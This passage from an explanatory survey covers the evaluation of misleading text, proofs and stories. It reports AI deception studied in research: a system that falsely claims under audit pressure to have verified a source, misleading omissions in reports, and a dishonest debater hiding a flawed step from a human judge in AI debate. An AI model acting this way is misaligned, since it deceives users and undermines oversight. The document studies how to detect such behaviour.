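| SummaC-Conv | Separate sentences | 56.54 | 55.68 | 55.85 |
| AlignScore | Separate sentences | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| ROUGE-2 | Word pairs shared with the source | 54.57 | 54.63 | 54.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Whole text | 61.14 | 54.44 | 58.71 |
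| Qwen3 32B | Whole text | 65.80 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |

FActScore did no better than chance. This was almost inevitable, because the false summaries contain the same events as the correct ones and FActScore ignores their order. The result mostly confirms that the benchmark works as intended.

The metrics that check sentences separately did slightly better, but none scored above 57. Their small lead over chance may have little to do with order. ROUGE-2 only counts shared word pairs and still reached 54.71, probably because the misleading summaries are worded a little differently. GPT-4o mini wrote them, while the correct summaries came from existing datasets.

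Reading the whole text helped only a little. The best whole-text judge, GPT-4o mini, would still rank the lie first in more than a third of random pairs.

### Adding a label for order

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a checker called DoveScore, which keeps the separate facts and adds a score for their order. A model first splits the text into event facts, such as "the employer dismissed Mara", and descriptive facts, such as "the employer makes train brakes". It checks each fact against the source. It then lists the supported events twice, once in the order of the source and once in the order of the text being checked. The final score is

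$$\text{DoveScore}=\alpha\,S_E\,S_{EO}+(1-\alpha)\,S_D.$$

Here $S_E$ is the share of event facts that the source supports, $S_D$ is the same share for descriptive facts, and $\alpha$ is the share of all facts that are events. The order score $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists.

Take the misleading account of Mara's case and add the true sentence about train brakes. There are now four events and one descriptive fact, so $\alpha=0.8$. The source supports everything, so $S_E=S_D=1$. With two of six pairs reversed, $S_{EO}=2/3$, and the account scores

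$$0.8\times1\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.2\times1\approx0.73.$$

FActScore would give it 1. The correct account gets 1 from both.

If the journalist in the example adds 15 more true descriptions, $\alpha$ falls to 0.2 and the misleading account's score rises to 0.93, although the events are as misleading as before. DoveScore is also a weighted average, so good parts can still make up for a bad one.

The other weakness is that every reversed pair lowers the score by the same amount. If the journalist swaps only the report and the dismissal, the report looks like revenge, and the score is 0.87. Swapping only the new job and the fine also gives 0.87, though that change hardly matters to anyone judging Mara or her employer.

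On MontageLie, GPT-4o mini averaged 50.45 when it judged separate facts, 64.23 when it judged the whole text, and 65.25 when it judged facts and their order using DoveScore. The last two averages are too close to show that one method is better, and DoveScore did worse than the whole-text judgment on the extreme level (57.87 against 58.57). But on this benchmark, adding a label for order was enough to make up for what judging facts separately misses.

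DoveScore's remaining errors come from the model's mistakes in carrying out the method, not from the formula. If the model split, checked and sorted the events perfectly, every correct summary would score 1 and every lie would score less than 1, giving an AUC-ROC of 100. Zheng and colleagues identify sorting the events as the step that most needs work.

### Is the order a quality of the whole?

Zheng and colleagues describe their lies as made entirely of truthful statements. The individual events did happen, but the model that wrote the lies was told to present each event as happening after the previous ones. A reader of such a text would come away believing that Mara reported the fault after she lost her job, which is false. This false claim is about the order of two events, so a checker that splits the text into single events misses it.

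MontageLie is strong evidence against isolated labels but weak evidence against local labels in general. A checker could add statements such as "the dismissal came before the report" to its list of facts and check them against the source like any other. It would only need to check consecutive events, because the whole sequence is right if each event happened before the next one. For 20 events, that takes 19 checks instead of the 190 needed to cover every pair.

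Such a checker would have to work with the order in which events happened according to the text, which can differ from the order of telling because novelists and honest reporters often use flashbacks. Zheng and colleagues also rewrote their texts with flashbacks and similar devices while keeping the meaning, and the judges' scores barely changed.

The results also do not show that whole-text judges solve the problem. The judges were small and mid-sized models, and even the best was not far above chance. Because they often missed the false order, we cannot learn from them how much a good judgment of the whole text would add. Much stronger models exist in 2026, but Zheng and colleagues did not test any of that class.

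### What readers infer

True statements can mislead even when they are in the correct order. Suppose Mara's employer had decided to dismiss her, for unrelated reasons, a month before she reported the fault. "Mara reported a safety fault, and her employer dismissed her" gives both events in the order they happened, but most readers will infer that the report led to the dismissal.

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, discuss a similar sentence about a man who had a fight with his partner and decided to break up with her. They criticize fact-checkers that translate claims into formal logic and accept a claim if it is *sound*, meaning that it follows by valid steps from true premises. They argue that sound claims can mislead because people draw inferences that don't logically follow from them.

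In one of their examples, the only known fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It follows logically that tariffs for France or some other European countries will go up 10%, since an "or" statement is true whenever one side is. But readers will conclude that other countries might face higher tariffs, which the evidence doesn't support.

The distinction also matters for checkers that split texts into facts. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) accept that these methods are limited because true statements can still mislead. Soundness depends on what the statements mean, while whether they mislead depends on what people take from them in context. Splitting a claim may therefore preserve its truth but lose what it implies. Among the 121 works they reviewed, they found no criterion that would guarantee even that splitting preserves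 truth.

Chan and colleagues propose a remedy, *claim expansion*, that uses local labels again. A language model lists the conclusions that readers are likely to draw from a claim. A checker then tries to verify each conclusion, and the claim's score depends on the share it can verify. For the second account of Mara's case, the list might include "Mara reported the fault after losing her job" and "Mara wanted revenge". The first is false and the second is unsupported, so the score would drop.

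Chan and colleagues do not test this method, and it may penalize harmless statements. People who read that the Federal Reserve may raise interest rates naturally infer that it may also not raise them. Chan and colleagues call this inference acceptable, but it doesn't follow in formal logic, so a checker that verifies the expanded list by formal logic would lower the score of an honest sentence. The method also depends on a model that can predict what readers will infer from the text, which is close to having it judge the whole text.

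### What a text leaves out

A text that misleads by omission may contain no false statements, not even about the order of two events, in which case a labeler has no span to mark.

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how facts disappear when several AI agents discuss an issue. They used news stories and moral dilemmas from Reddit, and had GPT-5 split each into atomic facts, about 16 per story and 12 per dilemma. Each agent started with an opinion and some of the facts. The agents discussed the issue for three rounds, and after each round GPT-5 recorded which of the original facts they still mentioned.

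In one of the dilemmas, the writer plans to say nothing more about a boyfriend's expired passport and to go on their holiday alone if necessary. The writer has already reminded him several times. If the discussion omits the reminders, the remaining facts are all true, but the writer seems much less considerate.

Wan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the full list of facts and the subset that remained, and asked whether the subset was likely to give a reader a significantly incorrect understanding of the event through omission, framing, emphasis or a mistaken idea of what caused what. After one round, GPT-5 judged that the facts at least one agent still mentioned were misleading in 31.0% of the dilemmas and 33.9% of the news stories. After three rounds, the figures were 64.5% and 58.4%. FActScore would give all these subsets a perfect score, because every fact in them comes from the original.

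The rate was around 90% or higher after each round for facts that every agent still mentioned. But those lists may have been very short, and a list of two facts could be uninformative rather than misleading.

Counting the missing facts would not identify the misleading subsets. The correlation between the share of facts kept and the misleading label was −0.259 for the dilemmas and −0.305 for the news stories, so the share kept accounts for only about 7% and 9% of the variation in the labels (the squared correlations). Some of the rest must come from which facts disappeared, since losing a caveat can mislead readers more than losing a date. Some may also come from errors in GPT-5's labels. The human checks that Wan and colleagues describe covered other parts of the study, such as which facts were critical, but not these labels.

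### Finding the place of an omission

An evaluator who has the source can still point to an omission by labeling the span of the source that contains the missing fact, rather than a span of the output.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, did something similar for news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the full article focuses on concerns that the operations were too aggressive and affected ordinary immigrants. The researchers had models describe what a person would understand from the preview alone and from the full article, and label the preview as misleading if the two descriptions differed substantially. They kept only cases on which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 agreed. Human annotators confirmed more than 94% of the labels.

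In 67% of the misleading previews, the main problem was missing background or conditions. Li and colleagues allowed corrections to add at most three words, which was often enough to fix these headlines. But they had excluded previews that their own reference corrections could not fix within this limit, so the benchmark makes omissions look easier to repair than they are. When a preview misled mainly through its picture, changing the headline worked less than half the time.

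Models repaired misleading headlines much more often when the omission was identified for them. The models that Li and colleagues tested fixed between 73% and 95% of the headlines when given a reference explanation of what was missing and why it mattered. When they were told only that the preview was misleading, the success rate fell to 17%.

Larger judges also did much better at detecting these omissions. On a test with equal numbers of misleading and honest previews, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters was right 86% of the time, compared with 68% for one with 8 billion. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy to 86%. These judges had both the preview and the article, and the benchmark excludes cases on which the two labeling models disagreed, so accuracy on ordinary news would probably be lower. Still, the comparison gives some reason to expect stronger judges to improve on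 the MontageLie results too.

Often there is no single source, as when someone asks for an overview of a field. The evaluator can then list what a good answer should contain. Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, verify each atomic claim in an answer and measure how many of the expected aspects the claims cover. Their method correlated strongly with human judgments. The completeness label that Wu, Hu and colleagues use for long-form answers serves a similar purpose.

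However, how much an account covers and how misleading it is are different qualities. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that describes a plan as approved when the approval depends on a safety review. Suppose the evaluator's list contains two facts, the approval and the condition.

| The report mentions | Share of the list covered | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|
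| Neither fact | 0 | No |
| Only the approval | 1/2 | Yes |
| Both facts | 1 | No |

A report that mentions neither the approval nor the safety review it depends on is incomplete, but it doesn't mislead readers about the approval. A report that mentions only the approval does mislead them, yet it gets a higher coverage score. Leaving out the review is misleading only if the report mentions the approval, so the two facts interact, like the clash between the flight and the hotel. The evaluator can handle this by adding "if the report mentions the approval, it also mentions the safety review" to the list. That rule is still a local label, but someone has to think of it in advance.

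People also disagree about what belongs on such a list. When Wan and colleagues showed annotators two facts and asked which was critical for discussing an issue, the answers matched GPT-5's labels 76.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Agreement was higher, at 90%, on whether an agent's text contained the facts it was supposed to contain.

Emphasis is harder to put on a list. A report on a new drug might describe its benefits for nine paragraphs and mention a fatal side effect in half a sentence near the end. It covers both facts, states them correctly and keeps the events in order. An evaluator could require serious risks to appear early or get a certain amount of space. But how much space is enough depends on the rest of the report and on what its readers already know, so judging the whole report is simpler and probably more reliable.

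### Conversations that mislead gradually

In a conversation, a false impression can build up over many turns. Suppose a car was in a crash in 2022 and a buyer asks the seller about its history. The seller truthfully replies that the car has had one owner, it has never failed an inspection, and all the repair bills since 2023 are available. The table shows how the buyer's estimated probability of a past crash might change.

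| After | Buyer's estimate | Distance from the truth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.70 | |
| One owner | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| No failed inspections | 0.15 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| Repair bills since 2023 | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.10 |

No reply is false, and none shifts the buyer's estimate of the chance of a crash by much, but together they make the buyer almost certain there was no crash. An evaluator who flags only replies that shift the estimate by more than 0.10 would flag nothing.

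*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces a measure of this kind, called *belief misalignment*. A language model estimates what the listener believes about each relevant feature of the situation, and the measure compares those beliefs with the truth. The paper contrasts this with earlier measures that check isolated statements for deception or record how much each one changes a belief.

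The last column of the table shows that the two approaches can be compatible. The changes are telescoping labels, so they add up to the total increase in the buyer's error, 0.25. They lose information only if the evaluator applies a threshold to each one.

Fogliato and colleagues define deception over the complete transcript of a conversation. Under their definition, an AI system deceives if it conveys something that conflicts with the reference materials for the case or goes beyond what they support, and the error is serious enough to affect what the user understands or decides. The system may convey the false idea outright, by implication, by selective omission, by endorsing something the user said, or through the relation between turns. They rejected counting only plainly false statements of fact because that would miss most of these cases. They also left out intent, which a transcript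 doesn't reveal.

One of their criteria covers systems that give in to pressure over several turns. In the example, a system tells the user that it cannot access a source, but when the user later asks for an explanation suitable for an audit, it claims to have verified that source. Labeling the later turn in isolation would miss the contradiction, but a prefix label can mark exactly where the system misled the user. A later correction does not cancel the fault, so a transcript that ends with an accurate account can still fail.

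In their audit, judges read 120 complete conversations with GPT-5.5 and checked each against ten criteria, such as misleading omission and fabricated evidence. A conversation passed only if it met every criterion that applied. As judges, GPT-5.5 passed 82% of the conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 80%, and Grok 4.3 passed 95%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same pass rate but gave different verdicts on 26 of the 120 conversations.

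Fogliato and colleagues then dropped the criteria and asked each judge for one verdict on whether the system had been deceptive. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each passed 84% of the conversations but still disagreed on 20, and Grok 4.3 passed 99%. So splitting the judgment into criteria was not the main cause of the disagreement. These judges were far stronger than those in the MontageLie tests, and they read the whole conversation both times. They apparently differed on what counts as deception. With the criteria, Opus 4.7 more often objected to mild concessions under user pressure, and GPT-5.5 to literal factual errors.

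## Mathematical proofs whose steps pass and whose argument fails

Suppose someone asks a model to prove that $n^2+n+1$ is never divisible by 3 when $n$ is a whole number. The model returns two lines:

1. If $n=3k$, then $n^2+n+1=3(3k^2+k)+1$, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 3.
2. If $n=3k+2$, then $n^2+n+1=3(3k^2+5k+2)+1$, which also leaves remainder 1.

Both lines are correct, but the claim is false, since $1^2+1+1=3$. The proof omits numbers of the form $3k+1$, such as 1, 4 and 7, for which the expression is always divisible by 3. Someone who labels the proof line by line has nothing to mark, because the error is a missing case.

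If the model had added "so $n^2+n+1$ is never divisible by 3", a prefix labeler could mark that line because it doesn't follow from the two cases. An isolated labeler could also reject it by trying $n=1$, but only because the claim is false. If the proof instead skipped the same case while arguing that a square never leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, the closing line would be true, and an isolated labeler would pass it.

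### Faults between the steps

Missing cases are one of four faults that Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar Colosseum*, give as reasons why sections that look plausible separately can fail as a proof. The examples here are invented:

- **A missing case**, as above.
- **A result used outside its assumptions.** Section 2 proves a bound for positive numbers, and section 5 applies it to a number that could be zero.
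- **Drifting notation.** The letter $d$ is the degree of a polynomial in one section and the number of its variables in another, and the proof uses a bound on the first as if it were a bound on the second.
- **The wrong conclusion.** The problem asks for all solutions of an equation. The proof shows that three numbers are solutions but doesn't rule out others.

The misused result and the notation that changes meaning each involve two passages, so a labeler who has read both can mark the later one. A labeler can notice the wrong conclusion just by comparing the ending with the problem. A missing case is more like the omissions in misleading reports, where no span of the output contains the error. But it is easier to define, because the cases of a proof have to cover everything the theorem applies to.

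### How Hard2Verify labels a missing case

When Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of step labels, they had to decide how to treat such faults. They took 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in numbered steps. About 78% of the final samples were open-ended, with no short answer to check. They employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and each solution then went through three rounds of review. The finished benchmark has 1,860 labeled steps in 200 solutions.

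The annotators had the complete solution and an official one for reference, so these are full-context labels. Three of their rules matter here:

- A step is wrong if it rests on a wrong earlier step, even if its own reasoning is fine.
- If the derivation of an intermediate result misses a case, the step that states the result is wrong, and so is every later step that uses it.
- If the proof as a whole misses a case, the last step is wrong. The guidelines explain that the missing text leaves no concrete step to mark.

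Under the last rule, the labeler records a fault in the whole proof as an error in one step. In the two-line proof above, the labeler must mark line 2 wrong although its algebra is correct. The label on the last step now means "the proof is complete at this point", which a labeler can judge only by reading the whole proof. But the all-must-hold rule then gives the right verdict on proofs with missing cases, so the evaluator doesn't need a separate score for the whole proof.

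These rules make the labels less useful for finding the fault. A last step marked wrong may contain its own mistake, depend on an earlier one, or be marked wrong because the proof omits a case, and readers can tell which only from the annotator's written justification. Because steps that depend on an error are also marked wrong, the share of correct steps depends partly on where the error occurs. In a ten-step proof where every step uses the one before, a mistake in step 3 leaves 20% of the steps correct and a mistake in step 9 leaves 80%, though both proofs fail. Across the 200 solutions, 58% of the steps were correct, but the reported rates imply that only 42 solutions were fully correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72.

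Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as verifiers. Each model labeled every step, and a solution passed if the model accepted all of its steps. In a separate task, the models had to identify the first wrong step.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | First error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 86% | 94% | 63% |
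| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 81% | 91% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 98% | 59% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 98% | 16% | 1% |

GPT-5 missed about a fifth of the wrong steps but rejected 94% of the flawed solutions. One reason is that a flawed solution contains about five wrong steps on average, and catching any one of them is enough to reject it. This redundancy comes partly from the annotation rules, which count every step that depends on a mistake as wrong. Finding where the argument first fails is much harder, even for the best verifier.

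The weaker verifiers accepted nearly everything. A process reward model that scores 78.3 at finding first errors on an older benchmark of mostly easier problems scored 37.3 on this one. In one proof, Claude Sonnet 4 split the problem into cases by whether a number's whole part was odd or even and by the size of its fractional part, but it left out a case. Human annotators marked the step as incomplete, but a 36-billion-parameter verifier accepted it. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality for a single input and then used it for all inputs, and the same verifier accepted that too. The published scores combine missing cases with all other errors, so they don't show whether missing cases are especially hard to catch.

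### A verifier for the assembled proof

An alternative to loading the last step with a judgment of the whole is to ask for that judgment separately. Stellar Colosseum, a system from Google Research for writing long proofs with many AI agents, does both kinds of review:

1. Agents propose strategies and try to refute them until one is definite enough to develop.
2. Another agent divides the strategy into sections and records which sections each one may use.
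3. Agents write the sections, in parallel where possible. A reviewer checks each section against its assigned task and the finished sections it depends on.
4. The system assembles the sections, and a *global verifier* reads the complete proof together with the original problem and the earlier reviews.

The reviewers in the third stage already see more than an isolated section. But they check whether the section completes its task, and the list of tasks may leave out a case. The global verifier must therefore judge the proof against the original problem as well as check its internal consistency. Its instructions warn that a section's approval "is not itself a proof". It must also check whether the assembled proof relies on a claim that an earlier reviewer attacked or accepted only conditionally.

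Lin and colleagues run several such reviews and merge them without a majority vote, since one concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof. The final review attaches each defect to a section or claim. If a section misuses an earlier result, the review names both sections, so the label is local but covers both parts of the interaction.

The benefit of this last check is hard to measure from the published results. On TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from research papers in theoretical computer science, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30.3% by itself and 54.0% within Colosseum. But the full system also adds exploration, many parallel attempts, section reviews and revision, and Lin and colleagues don't report a run with the section reviews but without the global verifier.

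Lin and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a related experiment. They ran Colosseum once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The Flash run solved 55.0%. They then had Flash write eight critiques of each complete proof from the Pro run, and submitted that proof if Flash judged it correct in at least five of them, and the Flash proof otherwise. This raised accuracy to 71.0%, compared with 77.3% for a perfect choice between the two. Choosing by the verdict of the Pro run's own verifier gave 64.7%. So judgments of complete proofs help to separate good proofs from bad ones, at least according to the benchmark's automated grader. The experiment doesn't show how well the section reviews could have separated them.

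### Whole-proof and step-by-step checking compared

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found the opposite of the obvious prediction that step-by-step checking accepts too many broken proofs. They had GPT-OSS-120B judge competition proofs that human experts had graded. In one condition, it judged the proof as a whole. In the other, it split the proof into steps, judged each step highlighted within the proof, and accepted the proof only if every step passed.

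| | Whole proof | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (accepted proofs that were correct) | 73.6% | 89.4% |
| Recall (correct proofs that it accepted) | 78.5% | 36.4% |
| Accuracy | 89.1% | 85.1% |

These figures mean that for every 100 correct proofs in the set, the whole-proof judge accepted about 79, along with 28 flawed ones. The step-by-step judge accepted 36 correct proofs and only 4 flawed ones. It rejected most of the correct proofs because false alarms accumulate when a single one is enough to reject, as in the earlier example with 60 steps. Losing that many correct proofs may be tolerable for someone who needs one good proof from hundreds of candidates, but it would be a poor way to grade an exam.

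In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern when they varied only the instructions. A strict prompt that required a step-by-step check made models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. They suggest that a judge who works through the steps may miss a structure in the whole proof that resolves an apparent inconsistency. This is plausible, but the prompt also told models to accept a proof only if it rigorously justified every step, and that strictness alone could explain much of the drop.

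A judge that reads the whole proof can also miss a gap by filling it in itself. Naik and colleagues describe a judge that met an incomplete case analysis, invented the missing justification, and accepted the proof. Competent human readers do this too, filling small gaps without noticing. One of the paper's remedies is to ask the model to repair the proof, and to reject the proof if it needed a real repair. The judge then has to write down any missing case, which makes the gap visible.

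No single instruction found all 140 known errors. The strictest found 108, while a set of 12 found nearly all. For ordinary grading, Naik and colleagues combined five runs of a general prompt with seven specialized prompts, such as one for checking how the proof uses theorems, and accepted a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts were positive. On one dataset, this raised the balanced accuracy of a 35-billion-parameter model from 75.5% to 85.2%. This method divides the work by type of error, and most of the judges still read the proof as a whole.

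*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in smaller pieces, always with the complete proof in view. A second model decides whether each suspected error is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof only if this model confirms at least one invalidating error.

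They compared OSVerify with a vote among 16 whole-proof judgments, setting both to reject at most 5% of correct proofs. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of flawed proofs rejected was:

| Test set | Vote on the whole proof | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| Research problems (FirstProof-Eval) | 35.9% | 58.0% |

Most of the benefit of splitting came within two rounds, when the pieces were about quarters of the proof, and much finer pieces added little. The comparison supports searching for errors locally, but it also shows why Mahdavi and colleagues' step-by-step judge did badly. That judge treated any faulty step as fatal, whereas OSVerify assesses how the fault affects the argument.

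A proof can also contain a wrong step although its main argument is sound. Using stronger models, Nie and colleagues ran the system on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one, which human experts confirmed. After revision, the main conclusions of all 11 still held.

None of these judges is fully reliable. When Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 flawed proofs of two very hard problems, it accepted 7, although a much weaker model had written them. Giving GPT-5 a reference solution or taking the majority of five verdicts didn't fix this.

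### Formal proofs, where local checks are enough

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the *kernel* checks that each inference in a proof follows a fixed rule. If every inference passes, the theorem is proved, even though the kernel does not assess the overall argument.

This works because a formal proof has no gaps between its steps. Write $\Gamma\vdash C$ for "$C$ follows from the assumptions $\Gamma$". The rule for a proof with two cases is

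$$\frac{\Gamma\vdash A\lor B\qquad \Gamma,A\vdash C\qquad \Gamma,B\vdash C}{\Gamma\vdash C}$$

The conclusion below the line needs all three statements above it. In the proof about $n^2+n+1$, $A$ is "$n$ has the form $3k$", $B$ is "$n$ has the form $3k+2$", and $C$ is "3 does not divide $n^2+n+1$". The model proved $C$ in both cases but never proved $A\lor B$, that every whole number has one of the two forms. In ordinary writing this premise goes unstated, so it is easy to miss that it is false. In Lean the inference fails without a proof of $A\lor B$, so the missing case becomes a local error.

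Other faults of the whole argument also become faults in individual steps. An author who applies an earlier result must prove each of its assumptions. Notation can't change meaning partway through, because every use of a name refers to a particular definition. Each check is local, but it covers an inference together with the statements it uses. Because the kernel applies exact rules, adding steps doesn't add chances of a lenient judgment.

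The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is an extreme example. The hypothesis, which concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No one could have read that in a day, but the next day the developers and users of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

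- **The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis.** Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the version in Mathlib.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people reported compiling it and getting the same proof file.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with the one in Mathlib.
- **The proof is valid.** Besides Lean's own kernel, several independent checkers accepted it, including some in other programming languages.

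Software can do the last three. The first requires people who understand what the statement and its definitions are supposed to mean, but they have to examine a short statement rather than 17 million lines. The first also determines what the certificate covers. Torres describes the release as a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the match with the ordinary hypothesis in Mathlib, which is a narrower claim.

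An informal proof offers no such shortcut. Torres reports that on the day Alpöge released the code, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

Checking the statement becomes more important when an AI system writes it. The startup Axiom has a tool that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and looks for a proof, which a separate program checks step by step (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). If the translation is wrong, for example because it adds an assumption that makes the problem trivial, every step can pass, but the proof will be of a different theorem.

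Another difficulty with using Lean to check an existing informal proof is that the formal version can compile without following the original argument, as Cabral, Do and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProofFlow*. In one of their examples, the original proof derives a third result from a second one. A translation that didn't enforce this structure derived the third result directly from the first, which made the second redundant. Similarly, a translator could repair the proof about squares by proving the missing case without comment. Lean would then correctly certify the theorem, and the flawed proof would seem to have passed.

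Cabral and colleagues therefore record which steps depend on which and require the translation to follow that structure. They score each step by whether it compiles, how faithfully it preserves the meaning, and whether it depends on the right earlier steps, and average over the steps. On 184 undergraduate-level problems, their method scored 0.545, compared with 0.123 for translating the whole proof at once and 0.072 for translating step by step without the recorded dependencies. Part of the gap comes from the scoring itself, because their method automatically gets full marks for dependencies. They still rely on a language model to judge how well the translation preserves the meaning.

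Certification also does not make a proof understandable. Torres notes that the checks on the Riemann hypothesis establish the result without explaining it, and Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that a complete human explanation is still missing. If a good proof must show readers why the theorem is true, passing every local check is not enough, even in Lean.

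### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Most arguments about medicine, policy or software can't be written in Lean. One proposal for judging them is *AI debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. In a common version, one debater breaks an argument into smaller claims and the other picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check, so the judge never has to assess the whole argument. But the method depends on the honest debater being able to find a false claim.

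Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how this can fail, after experiments in which people debated physics questions, and called it the *obfuscated-arguments problem*. A dishonest debater gives a long argument whose steps all look plausible. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't say which step is wrong. The judge can't distinguish this from a dishonest debater complaining vaguely about a sound argument.

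Suppose Alice claims that $N$, the product of two very large primes, is prime. She argues that if $N$ were not prime, it would have a divisor between 2 and $\sqrt N$. She then divides this range into a million intervals and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Of these million claims, 999,999 are true. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test that shows $N$ isn't prime without revealing a divisor. But to win the debate, he has to find the interval that contains a divisor and keep narrowing it until he reaches the divisor. For large enough primes, no publicly known method does this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

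In this example the judge could run the quick test too, but many real questions have no such test. Seeing more of the argument doesn't help, because the judge and both debaters already have all of it. Unlike the proof with the missing case, this argument contains a false step that deserves a bad label, but nobody can find it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* as a reply in 2025. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true, instead of having to pick a false one. Alice then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

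This lets Bob express a doubt he can't locate. He can say that each interval has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the divisor. Every claim then looks almost certain, but the million small doubts add up to the conclusion that $N$ isn't prime. To beat Bob, Alice would have to show that some of his estimates are wrong, and she can't do that reliably unless she knows where the divisor is. As local labels, these probabilities remain useful even though none of them identifies the error.

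Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. One assumption is that the judge is right about the simplest claims. A stronger one is that the correct answer has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its claims change slightly. Alice's type of argument isn't stable even when $N$ is prime. If Bob lowers the probability of each of the million claims from 1 to 0.999999 and treats them as independent, the probability that all of them hold falls to about 37%. An honest prover could use a much shorter proof that $N$ is prime. But some true claims may have no known argument except a long chain in which every step must hold, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that an honest debater can win when defending those claims.

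## Stories: contradictions, setups and endings

Suppose a model writes a 20-chapter novel about Ines, whose father drowned when a ferry sank. In chapter 1 Ines has never learned to swim, but in chapter 14 she swims across the harbor. In chapter 2 she finds a key sewn into her father's coat, and nobody mentions it again. In the last chapter she discovers who sank the ferry, and it is a man who has not appeared before.

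Every chapter could still read well by itself. A labeler with the whole novel can highlight the two passages about swimming. The key is harder to label because the fault is that nothing comes of it. The ending is even harder, because the last chapter may be well written and contradict nothing, but the nineteen chapters before it don't lead to it.

### Contradictions between distant passages

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether models notice contradictions like the one about swimming. They planted them in human-written stories, mostly old tales and legends, to build a benchmark called FlawedFictions:

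1. A language model divides a story into three acts and lists facts that the first act establishes.
2. It rates how much each fact matters to the later plot. The researchers keep facts of middling importance, because negating a trivial fact changes nothing and negating a central one makes nonsense of the story.
3. A model rewrites the whole story as if the chosen fact were false.
4. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
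5. A model sees the changed lines and has to find a contradiction in at least four of five attempts.
6. At least three people check the result, and the majority decides.

About 70% of the stories passed the last check. The benchmark has 207 flawed stories and 207 originals, averaging 731 words. A second set has 200 stories averaging 2,703 words.

Models have to detect whether a story contains a contradiction and, if so, identify the sentences that contradict each other. A model gets credit on the location score for finding the planted contradiction in a flawed story, or for answering "no error" on an original. Always answering "no error" therefore scores about 0.5.

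| Judge | Accuracy, short stories | Location score, short | Accuracy, long stories | Location score, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Sentence pairs in isolation | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning in writing | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
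| English undergraduates | 0.76 | 0.68 | | |

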